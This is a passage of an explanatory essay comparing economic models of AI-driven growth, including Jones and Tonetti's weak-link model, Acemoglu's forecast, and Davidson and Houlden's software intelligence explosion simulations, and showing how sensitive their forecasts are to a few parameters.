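They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Because tasks are complements, the machines' share of costs would have fallen almost to zero as they got cheaper, and their fast improvement would have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy. In reality, new automation kept replenishing that share, which was 35% in 1950 and 42% in 2023. Without new automation, at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

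That figure depends heavily on its inputs. With a task elasticity of 0.1 the loss is at least 57%, and with 0.5 it is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. With half of ChatGPT's estimated rate of automation, the guaranteed loss could not exceed about 3%. The headline answer also changed, from "essentially all" in Jones and Tonetti's January draft to "around half" in a February talk that Markus' Academy (2026) summarised in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The exercise also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with no new tasks to take over, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have shifted their efforts.

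The losses are smaller for single industries. If automation had stopped in 1987, the computer industry would have lost at least 20% of its TFP growth and the car industry 57%. The later start date explains part of the difference, because the losses had less time to build up.

### A ten-year forecast from cost savings

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu published the best-known forecast that AI would have a small effect on total factor productivity (TFP). He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, as Liang (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, an essay on economists' disagreements about AI. For example, if AI made tasks that account for 5% of costs 13% cheaper, TFP would rise by 0.65%. Acemoglu's inputs give a rise of at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06% a year. US TFP has typically grown by 1% to 1.5% a year without AI.

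The formula applies Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result based on the cost-share rule for small changes. In the invoice example, the saving is zero when the firm first rents the machine and 30% after ten years. If invoices make up 1% of the economy's costs, the formula gives a contribution to TFP of about 0.3%. Acemoglu estimates how large such savings will be a decade from now, while Jones and Tonetti explain how they grow.

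The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about them compound. In a 2024 reply to Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and, using other inputs, got 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, more than ten times his figure. Assuming that AI would affect three times as many tasks as Acemoglu does, with savings three and a half times as large, would produce a gap of about that size.

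Two years of data have not settled the matter. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth seem small so far. They attributed a recent pickup mostly to older causes. This agrees with Acemoglu's forecast. But they also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the small effects could equally reflect the early part of a slow rollout.

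Acemoglu's formula has no term for research, so if AI helps people invent things, the gains from those inventions have to be estimated with another model. The formula also uses a rule meant for small changes, so it may be a poor guide if AI makes a large part of the economy's work almost free.

### Free software and free thinking

Jones and Tonetti use the ceiling formula for people who stay in their jobs. It puts the GDP gain from free software at 2% if the task elasticity is 0.5, and at less than 1% if it is 0.3, the value they prefer.

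Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and if half of that pays for thinking, infinitely productive AI would remove the cost of a third of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, they put the gain at 18% of GDP, although their formula gives 19%. The gain is limited because the other two thirds of the economy still needs inputs such as carers, builders and machines.

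The assumption that nobody changes jobs matters much more here than for software. The table compares the ceiling from Jones and Tonetti's formula with the ceiling if people and money move to the remaining tasks and are as productive as the people and money already there.

| Task elasticity | Free software, people stay | Free software, people move | Free cognitive work, people stay | Free cognitive work, people move |
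|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +2.9% | +19% | +78% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +4% | +50% | +125% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +8% | +238% | +406% |

If half of all paid work disappeared, many people would look for other jobs, so over a few decades the economy would probably get closer to the 78% gain than to the 19% gain. Spread over 25 years, a 78% gain would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling its usual rate, while a 19% gain would add 0.7 points. In the static example, cognitive automation alone can't produce explosive growth, but it can produce a large acceleration.

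Computing is a historical precedent for bottlenecks. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's observation that people now have on their desks about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers' share of US income has fallen since 2000, as one would expect if computing complements other inputs. Jones points out that a computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. The precedent applies only if AI also leaves people with most of the tasks around it.

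### Simulating automation that feeds on itself

The static examples fix the set of automated tasks and leave out new ideas. Jones and Tonetti's simulations let automation spread and ideas accumulate. Each year the economy spends a constant share of its output on research, which adds to the stock of ideas. Ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so machines become the cheaper choice in more tasks. Output rises, so research spending rises too. Research uses the same mix of goods as everything else, so automating production also automates research. Jones and Tonetti call this process a flywheel.

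In the first of two simulations of the flywheel at different speeds, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2% a year. The figure is 15% in Charles Jones's May 2026 slides.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

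These dates need to be read with care, because the second simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, and the US economy has not grown that fast in the 2020s. The result is more useful as a delay. If machines everywhere began to improve like computers, income would explode about 40 years later. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect the future to be a mix of them.

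What happens in the long run depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly the flywheel reinforces itself. When the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it,

$$\Phi = r\left(\theta_\ell + \frac{s}{1-s}\,\theta_k\right).$$

The returns to research, $r$, are one third. $\theta_\ell$ and $\theta_k$ are the percentage improvements in people and machines from 1% more ideas, and $s$ is the long-run cost share of machines, about 36%. Dividing $s$ by $1-s$ accounts for a richer economy also buying more machines. For private business, $\theta_\ell$ is 0.5 and $\theta_k$ is 4.13, so the bracket is 2.86 and Φ is 0.95. For the computer industry, $\theta_k$ is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

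Suppose output rises by 1%. Research spending also rises by 1%, which eventually yields a third of a percent more ideas, and these raise output by Φ percent. If Φ is 0.95, the first round adds 0.95%, the second 0.90%, the third 0.86%, and so on. Each round is 5% smaller than the last, so together they add up to 19%, on top of the initial 1%. If Φ is 2.06, each round is about twice as large as the last, and the total grows without limit.

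The same sum gives the long-run growth rate. If the population grows by 1% a year and Φ is 0.95, growth in income per person eventually settles at 19% a year. So even in the simulation based on past automation, growth eventually reaches nearly ten times today's rate, but it rises so slowly that it is still only 2.5% in 2075.

Weak links also delay the explosion when Φ is above 1. A one-variable equation with Φ at 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2% reaches infinity in 22 or 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years, because the remaining human tasks limit output until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

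Since 0.95 is so close to 1, modest changes to the inputs determine whether past patterns of automation would eventually produce an explosion. If the long-run cost share of machines were 38% instead of 36%, Φ would be just above 1. The actual share in 2023 was 42%. Jones and Tonetti's shortcut for estimating Φ from past data gives about 1.3 if the task elasticity is 0.5 instead of 0.3. But even with Φ at 1.3, the one-variable equation takes 167 years to reach infinity from 2% initial growth. For a forecast of the next few decades, how fast machines improve and take over tasks matters far more than whether Φ is above or below 1.

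### Bottlenecks inside the laboratory

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much AI could speed up research. He wrote the earlier chapter with Aghion and Charles Jones, but here he models a laboratory with a fixed budget rather than the wider economy. Each research task goes to a machine or a person, whichever does more per dollar. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit the lab's overall output.

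About a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. If all of these became infinitely productive while people kept their current tasks, research would go 2.25 times faster, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. But much of that third pays for microscopes, particle accelerators, buildings and electricity. If AI could make only half of it infinitely productive, research would go 1.44 times faster.

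Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If AI were infinitely good, taking over a quarter of the human tasks would make research four times faster, half would make it nine times faster, and 90% would make it 225 times faster. Benjamin Jones sets his threshold for transformative AI at a tenfold acceleration, roughly the jump in growth that came with the Industrial Revolution. At this elasticity, AI can't reach that threshold, however intelligent it is, unless it takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks. If it takes over 60%, machines need to become about 100 times as productive as they are now to reach the threshold, and if it takes over 80%, about ten times.

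So a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as Dario Amodei describes powerful AI, might speed up progress less than hoped in a field where most of the work happens outside the datacenter. Benjamin Jones expects the speedup to differ between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so a superintelligence could multiply progress in them enormously. Drug development and particle physics may speed up only modestly because they require a lot of experiments.

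Part of his evidence for strong bottlenecks comes from a study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how the output of research teams depends on their members in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Members' contributions appeared to be complements in every field, and the median estimate corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5. However, the study covered only people, and how well a team makes up for a weak member may be a poor guide to how well plentiful simulations make up for scarce experiments.

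He also points out that some research tools are already almost infinitely better than people. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly improved one step in drug design without speeding up the whole process much. These examples are good evidence that vastly improving a few tasks has limited effects. They are weaker evidence about an AI that could do most of the tasks, and in that case his own model gives a 225-fold speed-up.

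The gains from faster research then have to spread through the rest of the economy, where slow-moving industries limit overall growth again. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". A tenfold acceleration in software research could therefore leave overall productivity growth almost unchanged if housing and health care did not improve too.

He doesn't take this as a reason to dismiss AI. If it raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times higher instead of about 15 times higher.

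### One stock of ideas

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to economists' belief in weak links. But Jones and Tonetti also assume that there is a single stock of ideas, an assumption AI researchers have reason to dispute. In their model, discoveries about corn and about training language models add to the same total, which improves every kind of machine. Research spending is a fixed share of output, so research effort can grow only as fast as the economy.

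AI research may work differently, because in a software intelligence explosion research effort can grow while GDP barely moves. The returns to research in AI software may also be well above the one third that Jones and Tonetti take from the economy as a whole. If so, a single average would miss a feedback loop that could keep accelerating on its own. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model the automation of software research separately from that of other sectors, which helps explain why their model reaches a singularity within six years.

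The simulation based on the computer industry still has this problem. In it, each new idea improves machines more than twice as much, but AI draws on the same ideas as everything else, and those ideas accumulate only as fast as the whole economy can fund research.

Jones and Tonetti can answer that the economy has already had explosive progress in one sector. TFP in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, but overall growth did not accelerate. In their static examples, an AI-specific feedback loop that ran until software was free would still add only a few percent to GDP. Even if all cognitive work were free, they suggest that people may be needed for decades to do work such as sitting with a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building.

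This answer is strong if the loop improves AI only at tasks it can already do, as faster chips mostly did for computers. It is weaker if better AI also learns new tasks, or designs robots that can do them, because the loop then changes how fast automation spreads. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation spreads faster as ideas accumulate, but the model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't show what happens when ideas about AI get far ahead of other ideas. Adding a second stock would not remove the weak links, though it could make the simulated dates earlier.

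Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, thinks automation will spread much faster than Jones and Tonetti allow. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match typical workers by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, the task elasticity would stop mattering in the way Jones and Tonetti suppose, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply rather than people, though energy could still be a severe bottleneck. Bayesian Investor accepts the structure of their model, and expects it to produce much the same forecast as the blog if the earlier dates are used.

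## The case that AI research can outrun its bottlenecks

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion accept that weak links hold back the economy as a whole. They argue that AI software research is an exception because the AI it improves can also do the research. If an AI company finds a way to run its models on half as many chips, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. The extra researchers can start looking for the next improvement almost at once.

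The loop speeds up if the returns to research, $r$, are above 1. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes the usual way to test this, which needs only historical growth rates. For example, if the research effort in a field has grown by 50% a year while its algorithms have doubled in quality every year, $r$ is about 1.7.

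That test gives the direction of change but not its speed, or how long it could last.

### How fast, and for how long

Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to answer both questions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Their simulation begins on the day an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes that the company's computing power stays fixed from then on and that nobody slows the work to check for safety or legal risk.

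They use the idea production function, with $A$ standing for the level of AI software. Research input is a Cobb-Douglas mix of thinking work and experiment compute, $L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$, so the compute-labour elasticity is 1, which critics dispute. Thinking work rises in proportion to $A$, because better software runs more AI researchers. With compute fixed, the growth rate of software becomes

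$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \text{constant} \times A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}.$$

The new exponent $\alpha$ is the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than running experiments. In their median case, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.25. Only thinking work grows in this scenario, so they count only that as the input, and $r$ is $\alpha\lambda/\beta$, or 1.2. If experiment compute grew in step with thinking, $r$ would be 2.4 with the same exponents.

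Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies as a doubling of software. They estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. If full automation makes progress eight times faster, the first doubling takes 11 days, and each later one takes $2^{\beta-\alpha\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\alpha\lambda$ at 0.3, the range of $r$ that they consider gives very different futures:

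| Returns to research (r) | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time until software becomes infinite, if nothing limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | never |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 11 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | under 3 months |

Software can't really become infinite, since no algorithm will make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling and let $r$ fall by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. In the median case $r$ starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. Running their equations with every input at its median, software progress peaks at about ten times its recent pace after four or five months and then slows. The first year brings about four years' worth of AI progress. (They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing compute, so eight years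 of software progress count as four years of AI progress.)

### Which inputs are data

The three main inputs are the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden give ranges for all three, and the quality of the evidence behind them varies a lot.

In the paper, the initial speed-up ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would go with abundant thinking work, and their answers imply a factor of 10 to 28, depending on the question. The paper's own equation gives 15. In that equation, 30 times as many researchers raise the pace by a factor of only 2.8, because they get in each other's way, while researchers who think 30 times as fast raise it by 5.5. The median of 8 is a judgement informed by surveys. It is lower than these methods suggest, partly because weaker AI will already have found the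 easiest improvements.

The returns to research range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This input has the firmest basis in data, because it starts from Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Several adjustments raise that figure to 4, mainly because better algorithms also make AI more capable, and then lower it to 1.2, mainly because the supply of chips is fixed and easy improvements run out. Someone who accepted only the upward adjustments would predict an extremely rapid acceleration.

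Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching the ceiling, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They first compare the computing power needed to train the first fully automated researcher, perhaps $10^{28}$ operations, with a common estimate of $10^{24}$ for everything a human brain computes while growing up and learning a profession. The gap suggests room for about four factors of ten of improvement, and they allow for anything from two to six. They add another 4 to 10 because a learning system could be better than a brain. A person takes in little data for the size of the brain, most of it irrelevant to the job, and can share knowledge only by talking. The 4 to 10 comes from adding up guesses about such limitations. They call this input a massive remaining uncertainty and point out that researchers have never recorded gains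 of this size. The largest example they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years.

### What the simulation finds

Davidson and Houlden draw the inputs at random from these ranges, run the simulation many times, and count how often a given amount of progress happens within a short period.

| AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
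| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They ask readers to trust one significant figure at most. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now, and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast without a major change in how people build AI. They see this as a middle position. They cite more sceptical writers, including Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. At the other end, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, is roughly as fast as the most extreme fifth of their simulations.

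The one-year probabilities depend mostly on the judgement about the initial speed-up. To get three years of AI progress in a year from software alone, software has to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Under Davidson and Houlden's range, there is a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is above 6, and a 17% chance that it is above 20, the figure needed for ten years of progress. A model with no feedback, in which the pace of progress jumped once and then held steady, would give nearly the same one-year probabilities, because runs that accelerate and runs that fade roughly cancel out over a year.

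Feedback matters much more for short bursts. Without it, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 21% instead of 41%, and ten years' progress in four months would be impossible.

The result that thirtyfold progress won't happen comes almost directly from the assumed ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume the ceiling is at most 16 years of progress away, so no run can produce 30 years. The ceiling is a reasonable way to express a belief about the limits of algorithms, but the simulation adds no evidence for that belief.

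Even three years of AI progress in one year would be a lot. Getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years, and at recent rates effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows a thousandfold in that time. In this scenario, the growth would start with AI that already matches the company's researchers.

### Better choices of experiment

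Fixed computing power is the obvious bottleneck. A million AI researchers with chips for only a thousand experiments would spend most of their time waiting. Davidson and Houlden account for this by attributing half of progress to experiments. *AI 2027* argues that an AI company can also get more out of each experiment.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding skill from research taste. Coding skill determines how fast a team can set up its experiments. Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments a team can run. Better taste still helps, because a team that picks better experiments learns more from the same chips.

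Taste could sustain an explosion by itself. Suppose compute is fixed and coding no longer limits anything, so that research effort is proportional to the value of the average experiment. If every doubling of software makes that value double $m$ times, the growth rate of software is proportional to

$$A^{m-\beta}.$$

Progress accelerates if $m$ is greater than $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.25, each doubling of software makes the next one need 19% more research effort. If AI's taste improves by more than 19% per doubling, progress speeds up even without more chips or workers. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, and finds that its fastest simulated takeoffs usually involve one. In other runs the acceleration dies out, and reaching superintelligence, which means AI far better than the best humans at almost every kind of thinking, requires more compute.

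The argument offers a way around the bottleneck that economists stress most, but it needs an estimate of how quickly research taste improves. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project said that data supported only some of its model's inputs and that the rest were intuitive guesses. Using the model, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance that it would arrive within three years. His own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing, and the possibility that researchers would switch to work that needs fewer experiments.

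The forecasters revised the model in August 2026 to simulate the training run of the leading AI model, because a better algorithm doesn't help until someone has trained a model with it (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The change makes takeoff somewhat slower. Davidson and Houlden had tested a similar change, in which faster progress requires shorter training runs, and found that it hardly altered their probabilities.

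Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Halstead reports that, in the evaluation's preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. This is some of the first direct evidence on taste, and it supports the view that AI can get more research out of a fixed supply of chips. But choosing a good experiment on a checkable problem is probably easier than choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next year, which may matter more for an explosion.

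### Sectors that speed each other up

A software feedback loop that would die out on its own might still accelerate if other sectors support it. Davidson and Houlden hold hardware and the rest of the economy constant. Davidson and colleagues instead let progress in one sector raise research productivity in others, and their simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Better chips run more AI workers, who improve both chips and algorithms. AI workers also raise output, and a richer economy can pay for more chips and research.

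Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive a condition for explosive growth that depends on labour's share of income, how fast ideas get harder to find in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they explain that growth explodes when a dollar spent on running AI ultimately brings back more than a dollar of output.

A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose AI does a share $f$ of the tasks in every sector, and the number of AI workers rises by 1%. With a task elasticity of 1, research input then rises by $f$ percent in every sector. Chips eventually get better by $r_H f$ percent, algorithms by $r_S f$ percent and general technology by $r_A f$ percent. Output rises by $f$ percent because AI does more of the work, and by a further $r_A f/\ell$ percent because technology is better. Here $\ell$ is labour's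 share of income, and dividing by it accounts for the extra machines that a richer economy buys. All these gains add AI workers, so growth explodes if

$$f\left(r_H + r_S + 1 + \frac{r_A}{\ell}\right) > 1.$$

Like Jones and Tonetti's Φ, this tests whether each round of gains is larger than the last. The beta of 0.2 for computer chips gives $r_H = 5$, and the beta of 3.4 for the whole economy gives $r_A$ of about 0.3. With labour's share at two thirds and Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 for software, the bracket comes to 7.6, and the threshold for $f$ is 13%. Davidson and colleagues also find that growth in their model would explode if AI did 13% of the tasks in every sector. They find that 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate, because successive rounds of gains shrink more slowly as $f$ approaches the threshold.

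The condition also shows how several weak loops can add up to a strong one. If the returns to software research are only 0.8, a software explosion with fixed chips would fade even if AI did all the research. But if AI also did 5% of the work in hardware research, in other research and in ordinary production, the total would rise by 0.32 to 1.12. At those levels of automation, no sector would explode on its own.

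Most of the loop's strength comes from chips, which supply 5 of the 7.6. In the simplified sum, automating a task in hardware research counts five times as much as automating one in ordinary production, and Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten in their column. If returns to hardware research fell to the economy-wide figure of 0.3, the threshold would rise from 13% to 34%. Decades of steady progress in chips support the high figure, but that progress also needed increasingly expensive factories, which take years to build. A loop that runs through hardware is therefore much slower than one that runs only through software.

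The other key assumption is a task elasticity of 1, which means that no human task can become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is why the 13% threshold is so low. If tasks are complements, each extra AI worker adds less as the number of AI workers grows, and the loop weakens over time. They respond that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the weakening. They also caution that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach infinity, and that they are describing a possibility.

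### Complementary tasks in the whole economy

*GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation of AI automation, keeps the feedback between sectors but treats tasks as complements, with a baseline task elasticity of about 0.6. If workers can move between tasks, the limit on output is about 6 times its starting level when AI does half the tasks and more than 300 times when it does 90%. Because this limit rises much faster than the automated share, people who expect automation to keep spreading worry less about bottlenecks than people who think it will stall.

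The simulation links that spread to investment. As Epoch AI describes it, investment buys computing power to train and run better AI, which automates more tasks, and the additional output pays for more investment. Research on hardware and software also increases the computing that each dollar buys. Adding chips, buildings or other capital quickly costs extra, which slows growth.

The predicted date when AI can do everything depends on another assumption, how much training it needs. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE estimates this by comparison with the human brain, as several older forecasts did, and its median inputs predict that in 2034 AI will be able to do all the work people do. The task elasticity affects output before then, but it is much less useful for judging whether the estimate of the training requirement is right.

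### The road to full automation

Someone who believes in bottlenecks can accept most of this and still object that the software models begin after the hardest part is over. Davidson and Houlden's model begins when AI can replace every researcher. In Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory, the last tasks left to humans limit overall progress, so the years before full replacement matter most.

The objection contains two worries. One is that gradual progress toward full automation uses up the easy improvements, leaving little room for an explosion when full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden concede that this makes their main simulation too optimistic. If the final system speeds up research thirtyfold, earlier ones might already have sped it up tenfold and moved software closer to its ceiling.

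They tested this with a version in which AI's contribution starts at 10% and grows steadily for five years, until it reaches the full speed-up. Because software would be at an earlier stage of development at the start, they raised the median returns to research from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling from 11 to 14 factors of ten. The chance of three years' progress within one year barely changed, at 59%. The chance of ten years' progress within one year rose from 17% to 32%, which they think probably comes from these higher inputs.

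Removing the head start for full automation didn't make the explosion smaller, which answers the worry about easy improvements reasonably well. But Davidson and Houlden chose the five-year path themselves, so the result doesn't address the worry that AI might take far longer than five years to do all the research, or might never do all of it.

The AI Futures Project does model that path. The original version of its model extended the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, until AI could replace all of a company's programmers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this method for its sensitivity to one input, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. Changing that input could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler alternative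 has eight inputs, treats research taste and programming as a single skill, and leaves out what happens after full automation.

Lifland and colleagues accepted much of this criticism in August and now give most weight to a different trend, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that this factor is now 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that it will be 20 when coding is fully automated. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated around May 2028.

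This forecast is less fragile than the old one. If programmers now work only 1.2 times as fast, near the low end of the evidence Kokotajlo considers, the date moves by just a year. The doubling time matters more, and if it is ten months, full automation would arrive in early 2030. Kokotajlo bases his estimate of the doubling time partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported that their coding speed-up had risen from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. He thinks they probably exaggerate, but a constant exaggeration would distort the size of the speed-up much more than its growth rate.

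By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had revised their forecasts again. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect AI to become able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Less than a year earlier, Lifland's median date for automated coding alone was 2032.

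Forecasters can now check their models against the early stages of AI-driven acceleration, but the results don't yet settle the argument. Amdahl's law also gives a 1.7-fold speed-up in research if AI does 41% of the work instantly, and the speed-up would stay at that level if AI's share then stopped growing.

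## The case that the models cannot carry a forecast

The forecasts of slow and fast acceleration come from closely related equations, and each depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well. Some researchers, including several who build such models, conclude that the equations are useful for deciding what to measure but can't support a forecast, because the results mostly reflect the forecaster's own assumptions.

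### One elasticity and the long run

Jones and Tonetti's Φ, which measures how strongly automation and growth reinforce each other, makes a good test case because Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for estimating it from history. In the long run of their model, income per person grows Φ times as fast as total output. The shortcut divides an estimate of the first growth rate by the second:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + x/(1-\sigma)}{3\%}.$$

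Only the 3% growth of total output is close to a direct measurement. Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection the 0.5% for people's yearly improvement at their own tasks. They derived 1.7% for $x$, the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, from ChatGPT's answers, and picked 0.3 for the task elasticity $\sigma$. Dividing $x$ by $1-\sigma$ gives the gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks.

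If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth, which they assume to be 1% a year. Changing only the task elasticity gives these results:

| Task elasticity | Φ from the shortcut | Long-run growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 4% a year |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 7% a year |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 41% a year |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | explodes |

The forecast switches from steady growth to explosion at a task elasticity of 0.32. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour and treat these as upper limits on the task elasticity, so the task elasticity could be on either side of 0.32. The automation rate $x$ matters just as much. At a task elasticity of 0.3, raising $x$ from 1.7% to 1.75% is enough to cross the threshold. If $x$ were half of ChatGPT's estimate, long-run growth would be 1.3% a year,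 slower than today.

The shortcut holds the other numbers fixed, but a full recalibration would change them too. If the task elasticity rises to 0.5 in Jones and Tonetti's full formula and nothing else changes, Φ is about 1.6. In an earlier draft, they fitted the whole model at 0.5 and got 1.4. All three methods predict an eventual explosion, but they give different estimates of its strength.

Even a misprint can change whether the model predicts an explosion. The full formula uses a parameter for how steeply tasks get harder for machines. The March draft prints it as 3.46, which gives a Φ of 1.13 and an explosion. The published Φ of 0.95 requires 3.93, which the draft lists beside 3.46 for a different parameter, so Jones and Tonetti appear to have swapped the two values.

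### Two drafts of the same paper

Jones and Tonetti released one draft in January 2026 and another ten weeks later, and comparing the two shows how such numbers change in practice.

| | January draft | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Task elasticity | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with people's | 5.0 points faster | 3.6 points faster |
| "Other" TFP growth at the start | −1.5% a year | −0.6% a year |
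| Growth in income per person at the start | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Long-run growth if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | explodes | 19% a year |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady growth | 4% higher | 3% higher |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady growth | 19% higher | 13% higher |

The elasticity can't explain every difference, because Jones and Tonetti also changed the starting ratio of capital to output and refitted how the difficulty of tasks varies. On 11 March, Coey took the January figures, including an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100, as typical of economists' forecasts. Eighteen days later, the main simulation no longer had an explosion. In July, Bayesian Investor reported a task elasticity of 0.2.

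Jones and Tonetti warned readers that the numbers would probably change, and in January they called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. Although the long-run conclusion reversed, the forecasts for 2040 and 2060 hardly changed, which might reassure anyone who cares about the next few decades.

But the stability comes partly from how the simulations are designed. Both start at a historical growth rate and speed up gradually, so they stay near the old trend for decades unless someone assumes that AI is different. Jones and Tonetti tried two such assumptions. In January they assumed that AI raises research productivity once, by 25%, a figure they called somewhat arbitrary, and the gain by 2040 rose from 4% to 22%. In March they assumed that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and income in 2040 was 2.4 times the trend. Neither draft has an input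 for what AI systems can do, and the industry data end between 2017 and 2023, as Bayesian Investor points out.

In the March draft, automation and people's own improvement should have raised adjusted labour productivity by 2.9% a year, but it rose by only 2.3%. Jones and Tonetti account for the difference with an unexplained drag of 0.6 points a year, shown in the table as "other" TFP growth, and in their simulation the drag slowly fades to zero. Once it was gone, growth would be about 0.6 points higher, which is more than the whole rise from 2% to 2.5% that they forecast for 2075. Some of the forecast acceleration therefore comes from this assumption and not from AI, though how much depends on how quickly the drag fades.

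### From small changes to thousandfold ones

Better estimates of the elasticity would not be enough, because the elasticity may change as the economy does. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much output would rise if AI multiplied the supply of remote work by a thousand. He fitted a CES function to American data since 2008 and found an elasticity of around 10 between remote and on-site work, which implies a roughly 300-fold rise. With an elasticity of 0.5, a figure he took from research on food spending, output would rise only 1.5- to 3-fold.

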